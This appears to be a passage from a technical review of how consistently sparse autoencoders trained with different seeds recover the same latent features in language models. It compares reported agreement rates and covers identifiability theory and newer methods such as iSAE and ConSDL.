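| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | 8 billion tokens | same | 42% of latents |
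| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | 1 billion tokens | nearest neighbour, decoder cosine at least 0.7 | 75% of latents on average |
| Li | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 16,384 | 200 million activation vectors | nearest neighbour, absolute decoder cosine above 0.9 | 20% of latents |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | 500 million tokens | one-to-one, no threshold | average cosine of 0.80 |

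Gerasimov and colleagues' 75 per cent is the same kind of quantity as Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent, because averaging the reappearance rates of all latents gives the same number as averaging the matched share across pairs of SAEs. Only about half of the latents are stable, so the 75 per cent is an average reappearance rate, not the share of latents that recur reliably.

A stricter threshold can produce a much lower figure from similar SAEs. Suppose two SAEs approximate the same direction, but each is off by 20 degrees, in unrelated ways. The cosine between their directions is then cos² 20°, or 0.88, which passes a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.9. Li's SAEs also had much less training than those of Paulo and Belrose or Gerasimov and colleagues, and the seeds differed in data order as well as initial weights. Both differences could lower the agreement further.

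The difference between 30 and 75 per cent probably comes more from the model, the layer and the number of latents than from how the latents were matched. Both studies used a decoder cosine threshold of 0.7, and both found that choosing one-to-one or nearest-neighbour matching made little difference. Paulo and Belrose's extra condition on the encoder must exclude some latents, but they found that encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. Gerasimov and colleagues' own method gave much lower agreement for some SAEs. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents, 32 per cent were stable and 47 per cent unstable, so the average reappearance rate must have been between 31 and 55 per cent.

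Song and colleagues' 0.80 can't be compared directly with these figures, because it is an average cosine and not a share of latents.

### How the SAE's settings affect agreement

Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' results the effect varied by model and layer. When they increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, the stable share fell from 51 to 32 per cent at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, rose from 42 to 63 per cent at layer 4, and hardly changed at layer 7 of GPT-2.

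Both teams found that agreement fell when more latents could be active at once. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, raising k from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 per cent and raised the unstable share from 5 to 12 per cent. It also improved the reconstruction, which explained 86 per cent of the activations' variance at k = 32 and 90 per cent at k = 80.

Longer training increased agreement in all four studies, except between Li's two SAEs with the same initialization. But it may not remove all the disagreement. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent. The share of stable features was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more slowly.

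Agreement also depends on the layer. Paulo and Belrose found similar agreement across the middle layers of Pythia-160M and less in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 22 per cent of latents were unstable at layer 4 but 3 per cent at layer 10.

The studies disagree about which type of SAE is the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total strength than between TopK SAEs. They note that earlier studies had reported more than 90 per cent shared latents for GPT-2, but with ReLU SAEs that had fewer latents. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs the most stable, though they reconstructed the activations less well:

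| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

Song and colleagues, in contrast, found that TopK SAEs agreed best. Their standard ReLU SAEs had many rarely active latents with low cosine similarities, which lowered the average. The other two teams compared SAEs on GPT-2 rather than Pythia, and Song and colleagues tuned each SAE type for agreement. The ranking may depend as much on the model and training settings as on the type of SAE.

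Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima, so training can settle in different ones from different starting weights. The TopK rule may make this worse because it is discontinuous, so a tiny change in one latent's strength can switch it on or off. Paulo and Belrose had still expected the different optima to share more features.

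### Dictionaries of different widths

Even if every seed gave the same latents at a given width, a researcher would still have to choose the width. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this choice matters in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each.

Leask and colleagues' method, SAE stitching, adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the error should fall. If the smaller SAE already represents that information, the latent adds it a second time and the error should rise. When they added latents from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768, those whose highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error,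 and those above 0.7 tended to increase it. They called the first kind novel latents and the second kind reconstruction latents.

Leask and colleagues could add the novel latents to the smaller SAE directly, but when they added reconstruction latents, they had to remove the similar latents already there. By alternating these two steps, they went from 768 latents to 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step. The smaller SAEs had therefore missed some features entirely. For two SAEs trained on Gemma 2, they used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.7, so the threshold that separates new information from old depends on the model or the SAE.

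Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues explain how training for sparsity could cause this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could use nine, one for each combination, and would need only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but "blue square" is no more basic than "blue" and "square".

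A threshold of 0.7 can hide this difference. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.707 with each. A "blue square" latent with that direction would count as a match for both the "blue" and the "square" latent at a threshold of 0.7, but for neither at 0.9.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. They conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a single correct set of features, and are unsure whether such a set exists. They recommend trying several widths and using the one that suits the task.

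### What different dictionaries do to attribution graphs

Disagreement between SAEs also affects explanations of how a model computes its output. An attribution graph shows how strongly each latent at one layer influences each latent at a later layer, by predicting how much a small change in the earlier latent's strength would change the later latent's encoder score. That score determines whether the later latent becomes active. Li tested how much of the graph from one SAE training run could be rebuilt using the latents from another.

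Pairing the latents one to one reproduced 22 per cent of the graph between seeds, measured by the squared size of its entries. Li then wrote each latent as a weighted sum of up to 32 latents from the other SAE, which reproduced 57 per cent. Random combinations with the same number of terms reproduced less than 1 per cent. At layer 3, a single latent from the other SAE closely matched 20 per cent of decoder directions, another 51 per cent needed a combination, and 29 per cent had no close match even with 32 latents. Much of the apparent disagreement between individual latents is therefore the same information divided differently.

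Researchers usually include only active latents in a graph, which makes the differences between seeds larger. When Li used all the latents of the second SAE, the weighted sums reproduced 85 per cent of the part of the graph that involves latents active in the first SAE. When Li used only the latents active in the second SAE, the figure fell to 47 per cent.

Most of the loss came from latents that narrowly missed being active. Only the 32 highest-scoring latents in these SAEs are active at a time, so if a latent ranks 32nd in one SAE and its counterpart ranks 33rd in the other, only the first appears in a graph. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the cut-off recovered 73 per cent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11 per cent.

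Even latents with closely matching directions can behave differently. In pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, the second latent was active in 84 per cent of the cases where the first was. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that, in image models, removing a latent's match had nearly the same effect as removing the latent itself for only 12 to 70 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and SAE.

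## When single directions fail to recur, does the subspace they span recur?

A latent can lack a counterpart in a second SAE for two reasons. The second SAE may have no latents in that part of activation space, so it fails to capture whatever the latent represented. Or it may span the same subspace with different directions. For example, one SAE might represent positions on a map with latents for north and east, while another uses north-east and south-east. Each latent is 45 degrees from the nearest latent in the other SAE, but both pairs span the same plane.

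The subspace seems to recur sometimes, but not always. Li could rebuild many of one SAE's directions only by combining several of another SAE's latents, and could not rebuild some even that way. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that even unstable latents, which reappear in at most 5 per cent of other SAEs, often span a subspace that every SAE finds, and that only the axes within it depend on the seed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as reconciling two earlier findings, that SAEs learn different latents and that those latents span similar spaces.

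### How many dimensions the unstable latents fill

If unstable latents were pure noise, their directions should be scattered over the whole activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the spread with the effective rank. They put the decoder directions of a group of latents in a matrix and computed its singular values σᵢ, which show how far the group extends along each of its main perpendicular axes. The effective rank is

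exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3. Values of 1, 1 and 0.1 give 2.3, because the third axis hardly counts.

In GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, the effective rank of stable latents was about 80 per cent of the number of dimensions, compared with 65 per cent for unstable latents and 59 per cent for latents that never reappeared. The researchers compared samples of equal size because larger groups fill more dimensions. In this space, 768 random directions would also score about 80 per cent, so the stable latents' score doesn't mean that they avoid a fifth of the space.

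The unstable latents are therefore unusually concentrated, but their effective rank is still 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 per cent of the 768 dimensions. They could occupy many small subspaces, within which each SAE is free to choose different axes, or one broad region in which each SAE places unrelated latents. The effective rank can't distinguish between these two cases.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

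Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the unstable latents of different SAEs lie in the same subspace. They took the r main axes of one SAE's unstable latents and measured how much of the squared length of another SAE's unstable directions lay in the subspace those axes span. The share was close to what the second SAE's own r main axes captured.

A large subspace can capture a high share by chance. Any fixed subspace with r of the d dimensions captures r/d of a random direction's squared length on average, so one with 60 per cent of the dimensions captures 60 per cent even if the two SAEs have nothing in common. The researchers report no random-subspace baseline for GPT-2, so their results don't show how far the overlap exceeds chance.

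The comparison they do make is still informative, because main axes fit the group they were computed from better than they fit an unrelated group. For 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the first 384 main axes capture about 89 per cent of the group's own squared length, but only 50 per cent of another random group's. If the unstable latents in each SAE were scattered independently, the two shares would be far apart. Similar shares would still have a weaker possible explanation, which is that all latents lean towards the directions in which activations vary most. Even unrelated latents from two SAEs would then have similar main axes.

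A second test partly addresses this. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell unstable latents from the rest by their decoder directions, then applied it to SAEs with other seeds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents it flags, was about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared and 0.67 with a looser cut-off of 10 per cent. The scores were almost the same on new seeds as on the original one. Flagging every latent would score about 0.2, because roughly a tenth are unstable.

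So unstable latents differ from the rest in a similar way in every SAE, and a tendency of all latents to point toward one direction can't explain that difference. But a subspace contains the opposite of every direction in it, so a linear classifier is poorly suited to detecting whether a latent lies in one. The classifier more likely detected a direction that the unstable latents tend to point toward.

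Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did compare the overlap between subspaces with the overlap expected by chance, though for a different group of latents. They selected latents that align unusually strongly with the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. Their overlap score is the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces. It equals 1 if one subspace contains the other, and averages max(p, q)/d for random subspaces of p and q dimensions in a d-dimensional space.

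| Model | Dimensions spanned | Overlap between seeds | Expected by chance | Share of the possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 455 of 768 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 of 4,096 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 of 3,584 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 of 4,096 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 25% |

The last column places each model's overlap on a scale from chance (0 per cent) to complete overlap (100 per cent). The values range from 19 to 42 per cent across all nine models compared, so these subspaces recur only in part. GPT-2's overlap of 0.68 is much less striking given that the chance level is 0.59.

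Jedryszek and Crook (2026) looked for a shared subspace and didn't find one. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, they studied SAEs trained on a model that predicts protein structures. Four latents responded to places where proteins bind zinc, and a fifth to a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. The researchers checked all five against a protein database. None had a close match in SAEs with other seeds, and their subspaces overlapped by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.36 for latents that respond to particular amino acids. The sample is small, and grouping the latents differently might change the result. But it suggests that an SAE can miss a meaningful feature altogether.

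### Twenty features in one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also created artificial data in which some features share a small subspace. They chose 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of them to a single plane and leaving the other 80 unrestricted. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all with the same strength. They then trained TopK SAEs on this data with different seeds.

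The latents for the 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every SAE and matched the true directions almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time and matched the true directions poorly. But as a group, they spanned subspaces that were clearly more similar across seeds than a random baseline.

The experiment shows that crowding features into a small subspace can make individual latents unstable. But the latents can't simply be rotated copies within the plane, because if each SAE had spread 20 latents around it, almost all of them would have matched at the threshold of 0.7. The low match rate suggests that many latents tilt out of the plane, or that few lie in it at all.

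The data also contained enough information to identify the individual feature directions, since about a third of the data points contain exactly one of the 20 features. The researchers took examples in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true directions than the latents had been. This isn't a practical method, because it requires knowing how many features to look for, but it shows that the true directions were still recoverable from data on which SAE training had failed to find them.

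### Concepts without preferred axes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs can be expected to disagree when a concept occupies several dimensions, because many sets of latents describe it equally well. The days of the week are one such concept. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE latents with similar directions and found that GPT-2 arranges the days in a circle at layer 7, the layer Gerasimov and colleagues used for their main experiment.

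Put Monday at an angle of 0 degrees and each later day about 51 degrees further round a circle of radius 1. The circle lies in a plane, so describing it takes two axes. Along an axis at angle φ, a day at angle θᵢ has the coordinate cos(θᵢ − φ), and

(1/7) Σᵢ cos²(θᵢ − φ) = 1/2 for every φ

The days vary equally along every axis in the plane, so PCA has no reason to choose one over another.

The circle seems to come from language itself. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one leaves these statistics unchanged, so they give no reason to start an axis at any particular month. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. In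 the theory, the word vectors for a cycle are made from pairs of sine and cosine waves, and shifting such a pair by any amount gives an equally good pair.

Only some concepts with several dimensions have this freedom. Engels and colleagues call a concept irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Location splits into latitude and longitude, which can vary independently, and a dog's breed is one of a list of exclusive options, so both concepts have natural axes. A circle is irreducible because it can't be split in either way.

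An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so without using its constant offset it needs at least three latents to reach every point on the circle. Suppose one SAE has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and another has them at 60, 180 and 300. The first represents Monday, at 0 degrees, with a single latent. The second represents it by adding its latents at 60 and 300 degrees, each with strength 1. Both SAEs can represent all seven days exactly with at most two active latents per day, so the training objective of a TopK SAE that allows two active latents doesn't favor either arrangement. Yet each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them would count as recurring.

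An SAE with more latents can give each part of the circle its own latent. If the days were seven exact points and the SAE had seven latents for them, using one latent per day would be sparsest, and separate training runs might well agree on it. There are more ways to divide the circle when the points are spread along it, for example because the model also represents the time of day, or when the number of latents doesn't match the number of points. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs used many overlapping latents for each such concept, far more than its number of dimensions required.

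They also compared different SAEs directly. The decoder directions aligned only weakly, but the latents' activity aligned strongly when the inputs came only from a single concept. These SAEs differed in type, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. We would also expect some agreement because all latents on a circle respond to the same underlying variable.

It is unclear how many unstable latents belong to concepts of this kind. The descriptions that Gerasimov and colleagues collected mostly mention spelling, not days, ages or colours.

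### What the unstable latents contribute

Unstable latents are active less often, respond more to fragments of words, and have less accurate descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how well a description predicts a latent's activity and found that perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents. But a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent will recur, since SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights could also score highly.

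The researchers switched off either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones, using more unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity. At the average frequencies, switching off 4N unstable latents removes about 1.6 times as many activations as switching off N stable ones. Even so, switching off the unstable latents reduced the explained variance only slightly, while switching off the stable ones reduced it much more. When the researchers put the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2, switching off stable latents also harmed next-token prediction much more.

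Unstable latents could be unstable because they have little effect on reconstruction. If a latent barely changes the reconstruction error, training only weakly constrains its direction. A latent that represented a real but rare property would also have a small average effect and an unstable direction, so a small average effect doesn't show that a latent represents nothing real.

Delisle and Tan found almost the opposite pattern among the latents with the largest individual effects. They removed latents one at a time and ranked them by how much each removal increased the model's prediction error. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The top 50 were also less reproducible than average in six of the nine other models.

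The researchers trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that put 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance along one direction v. An SAE can rebuild v from two latents with the directions

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u
d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

where u is any direction perpendicular to v. With equal strengths, the u parts cancel and only v remains. Another SAE can do the same with a different direction u′. If θ is 60 degrees and u′ is perpendicular to u, every latent in one pair has a cosine of only 0.25 with every latent in the other. The two SAEs rebuild the same signal, but the planes their latents span share only the line along v. In this case, neither the latents nor most of their subspace recurs.

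The cancellation also explains why these latents seem important. Removing one leaves the other's u part uncancelled in the reconstruction, which adds an error unrelated to the original signal. In four models, removing only the parts perpendicular to v did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole latents.

These latents are only about 1 per cent of those in use, so they needn't contradict the results for random groups. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents that lean towards v from the GPT-2 ranking, 77.5 per cent of the new top 50 had a match. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated (0.11 to 0.19, depending on the model).

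### Dictionaries built from recurring latents

If stable latents account for most of an SAE's performance, it might need few others. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by pooling latents from several SAEs, adding them one at a time and skipping any with a cosine of at least 0.7 to one already in the pool. They estimated how often each pooled latent reappeared. They then built new SAEs, each with 16,384 latents from the pool, and trained them briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

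The SAE built from the most frequently recurring latents explained nearly as much variance as the original. The one built from the least recurring latents did worse than an SAE that started from random weights and had the same brief training. Pooling even four SAEs was enough to favour latents that recur often. On four standard tests, the SAE built from recurring latents was close to an ordinary one:

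| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE from recurring latents |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a property of the text from one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

If the unstable latents had covered a large part of the activations that no other latents represented, leaving them out should have made the reconstruction noticeably worse. But explained variance is not sensitive to rare features, so an SAE could lose something like the zinc-binding latents and still score almost as well.

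In one run, the brief training also moved some latents towards less reproducible directions. Every selected latent initially had a reappearance rate of at least about 30 per cent, but some fell below that afterwards. This suggests that some of the less reproducible directions help with reconstruction.

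## When does sparsity determine the directions, and can SAEs be made to agree?

If the data allow many equally good dictionaries (sets of decoder directions), there is no reason to expect SAEs trained with different seeds to agree. Better training could make them agree if only one dictionary is best for the data. Statisticians call a dictionary identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to the order, sign and scale of its directions.

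### A round cloud and a cross

Suppose that activations are two-dimensional, and that each is the sum of two perpendicular directions weighted by independent random strengths s₁ and s₂. If both strengths follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability density of an activation x is proportional to

exp(−s₁²/2) × exp(−s₂²/2) = exp(−‖x‖²/2)

The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so the data form a round cloud. The coordinates along any other pair of perpendicular axes are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so no amount of data would be enough to identify the original directions.

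Now suppose that each strength is zero nine times out of ten and varies randomly around zero otherwise. Then 81 per cent of the activations are at the origin, 18 per cent lie on one of two lines, and 1 per cent lie elsewhere. With a little noise, the data form a blurred cross whose arms show the original directions.

A sparsity penalty can find the arms, but PCA can't, because the variance is still the same in every direction. An activation of length 1 on one of the arms has a single nonzero coordinate along the original axes. It has two coordinates of size 0.71 along axes turned by 45 degrees, so the sum of their sizes is 41 per cent larger. For the round cloud, the average of this sum is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes.

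### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

An SAE usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. To see when sparsity still gives a unique answer, start with a dictionary D that is already known. A code z for the activation x = Dz is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. The spark of D is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different k-sparse codes:

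1. Suppose that two k-sparse codes z and z′ give the same activation, so D(z − z′) = 0.
2. Together the codes use at most 2k directions, so z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries.
3. Any 2k directions are linearly independent, so z − z′ must be zero.

For example, three directions in a plane have a spark of 3 if no two are parallel. A point on one of the three lines has only one 1-sparse code, but most points in the plane have three 2-sparse codes, one for each pair of directions. The twenty features that Gerasimov and colleagues confined to a plane also have a spark of 3, so the guarantee fails if two of them can be active together.

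In d dimensions the spark is at most d + 1, and random directions almost always reach this maximum, so a random dictionary in 768 dimensions would easily pass the test for 64 active latents. A trained dictionary is much harder to check because computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. A simpler check uses the largest cosine between any two directions. But Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when directions far outnumber dimensions, this check can only certify codes with up to roughly √d active latents, or about 28 in 768 dimensions.

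SAE researchers don't know the dictionary in advance, and finding it is a separate problem. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same spark condition is enough, provided that the examples are sufficiently varied. With m directions there are "m choose k" possible sets of k. If the data contain k + 1 examples of every set, with random strengths, then with probability one any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes is the original one, up to order, sign and scale. The main idea is geometric:

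1. Examples that use the same k directions fill a k-dimensional subspace.
2. Another dictionary can reproduce them only if k of its own directions span that subspace.
3. The subspaces intersect, which fixes the individual directions. With k = 2, for example, the plane of directions 1 and 2 meets the plane of directions 1 and 3 only along direction 1.

With 16 directions and 3 active at a time, there are 560 possible sets of active directions, so 2,240 examples suffice. In the toy experiment described earlier, Song and colleagues used 50,000 examples, but their standard ReLU SAEs recovered very little. Training can therefore miss the right dictionary even when the data determine it.

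For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, the theorem's guarantee requires about 10¹⁸² examples, whereas SAE training typically uses billions at most. But that many examples are sufficient, not necessary, for recovering the features. With 80 features and 8 active at a time, there are 29 billion possible sets of active features, yet Song and colleagues' SAEs recovered nearly all the features from 50,000 examples.

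Song and colleagues also connect the theorem to TopK SAEs. If the encoder recovers every k-sparse code z from the activation Dz, then two different k-sparse codes can't produce the same activation, because the encoder gives only one output for each activation. The spark condition therefore holds. Researchers can test approximately whether an SAE recovers codes this way and measure how well it reconstructs activations, but they can't verify that a language model's activations come from a sufficiently varied set of sparse codes.

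### How language-model activations may break the assumptions

The theorem assumes exact reconstruction, but even good SAEs leave part of the activations unexplained. It also assumes that every set of k features occurs, although features in language are strongly correlated. If two features always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them.

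Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, without assuming that true features exist. The analysis concerns SAEs with a penalty on total strength and an ideal encoder. For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, one of the conditions implies

cos θ ≤ 1 − v/a

where a is the average strength of latent 2 and v is the lowest strength it has while latent 1 is off. If the latents are sparse and independent, latent 2 is sometimes off at the same time as latent 1, so v = 0 and the formula allows any angle. Dense features can be more restricted. If the latents are never off together and v is half the average, their directions must be at least 60 degrees apart. If they are closer, a small change to the dictionary lowers the loss, so training won't settle there.

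The same analysis explains why an SAE splits broad features. Suppose one latent represents base64 text and another represents digits in base64, so the second is zero whenever the first is. Dorrell's full condition then requires the two directions to be identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both latents. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that three narrower latents replaced a single base64 latent in a larger SAE. In such cases sparsity may determine the directions, but they aren't the ones a person would choose and may not be the ones the network uses.

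Rare features cause a different problem, because the training data may contain too few examples to fix their directions. In an extreme case, Li's SAEs had almost no matching latents after training on only 12,288 activation vectors. The choice of data also matters, since Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training dataset but violated them more as datasets became less similar to it.

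### Rotating the activations and the dictionary together

Sparsity can pick out directions without favouring the network's native axes. Take any rotation Q of the activation space. Replace each activation x by Qx, each decoder direction dᵢ by Qdᵢ, the constant b by Qb, and the encoder's weight matrix W by WQᵀ. The encoder now computes

WQᵀQx = Wx

so every latent has the same strength as before. The reconstruction error is also unchanged, because

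‖Qx − Qb − Σ fᵢ(x)Qdᵢ‖² = ‖Q(x − b − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ)‖² = ‖x − b − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖²

The sparsity penalty and the TopK rule depend only on the strengths, and the decoder directions still have length 1, so the whole loss stays the same.

So every good dictionary for the original activations has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones. If two SAEs trained on one model agree, they do so because of the shape of the activation distribution, such as the arms of the cross, and not because of the units' axes. Those axes can still influence the shape. For example, outlier coordinates stretch the distribution along particular axes, and an SAE may then find those directions.

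The training procedure can also break the symmetry. Adam treats the coordinate axes differently from rotated ones, as discussed earlier, and two SAEs with the same initial weights may agree for that reason. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) rescales each coordinate separately before training, which also makes the result depend on the axes. To measure the influence of the axes, one could train one SAE on the original activations and another on a rotated copy, rotate the second SAE's directions back, and compare the two sets. If they agreed less than those of two SAEs trained on the original activations with different seeds, the axes would be influencing the training.

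Other approaches use the native axes deliberately. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study data that an unknown, possibly nonlinear function produces from hidden variables. By looking at which observed coordinates each hidden variable affects, they can separate groups of variables, such as those that affect two sets of coordinates and those that affect only one. A rotation would generally make every hidden variable affect every coordinate, destroying this information.

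### Three obstacles to agreement

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, name three properties of SAEs that are obstacles to a unique solution: one-sided strengths, poorly separated directions and weak encoders.

Since the strengths can't be negative, an SAE often learns pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions. Suppose activations are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1. An SAE could set its constant to −1 and use a single latent, whose average strength would be 1, or set the constant to 0 and use two opposite latents, whose combined strength would average only 0.5. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the pair. Dorrell uses one-dimensional data to explain why real SAEs contain such pairs, in which one latent or the other is active most of the time. An exactly opposite pair reduces the spark to 2, so the uniqueness theorem no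 longer applies.

Poorly separated directions can give the same activation several equally sparse codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents. Take these four directions in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The activation (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂ and also, up to rounding, 0.75d₃ + 0.75d₄. Both codes use two latents, but they share none. Two SAEs whose decoder directions match perfectly can therefore still describe the same input differently.

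The encoder is weak because it computes all the strengths in a single step, whereas finding the best sparse code usually takes many steps. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the effect on artificial data with 3,072 known directions. They kept the decoder of a trained ReLU SAE and searched for the best code for each activation separately. The correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98, and the explained variance rose from 66 to 89 per cent.

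Nelson and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. They assume that both SAEs reconstruct well and that their dictionaries roughly preserve the length of any code that uses only the latents active on two randomly chosen inputs. They also assume that no two latents always occur together and that strengths vary enough. While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

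### Signed latents and better encoders

To address the obstacles, Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, adding them one at a time. First, they let strengths be negative and kept the k largest in absolute value. They then added a penalty on dictionaries that fail to preserve the lengths of codes, applied to the 2k latents that respond most strongly to each input. They call the SAE with these two changes iSAE. Finally, they gave the encoder five steps instead of one.

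Each version was trained several times on layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. Code overlap is the share of latents active in either SAE that are active in both.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Signed strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
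| Signed strengths and length penalty (iSAE) | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

Signed strengths account for all of the gain. An overlap of 0.40 means about 23 shared latents out of 40, and 0.63 means about 31. The length penalty slightly reduced agreement on Pythia but increased the code overlap on the image model DINOv2 from 0.52 to 0.59. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the worst agreement. It is flexible enough to find good codes, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that it is difficult to train.

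On artificial data with 4,096 random directions, the same changes worked much better. Dictionary agreement rose from 0.61 for TopK to 0.94 with signed strengths and 0.999 with the five-step encoder. But part of this gain came from how the data was constructed. The true strengths could be positive or negative, so a TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 latents to represent them exactly, and it had only 4,096.

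### A separate search for every code

Choi and colleagues go further and remove the encoder. Their method, ConSDL, alternates between searching for the best sparse code for each activation while the dictionary is fixed, and improving the dictionary while the codes are fixed. The sparsity penalty makes the latents' strengths too small, so after choosing the active latents, ConSDL recalculates their strengths without the penalty. It also penalises very similar directions that are active on the same input, to avoid duplicates.

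In the artificial data, an average of 60 directions were active in each example. When all directions were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered them well only if there were few enough:

| True directions | Average cosine with TopK directions |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

The last score is close to what unrelated directions would achieve. ConSDL recovered the directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings tested, including those where some directions were much more common than others. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the directions, and the TopK SAEs failed because of how they learn. Across methods and settings, agreement between seeds correlated strongly (0.90) with recovery of the true directions.

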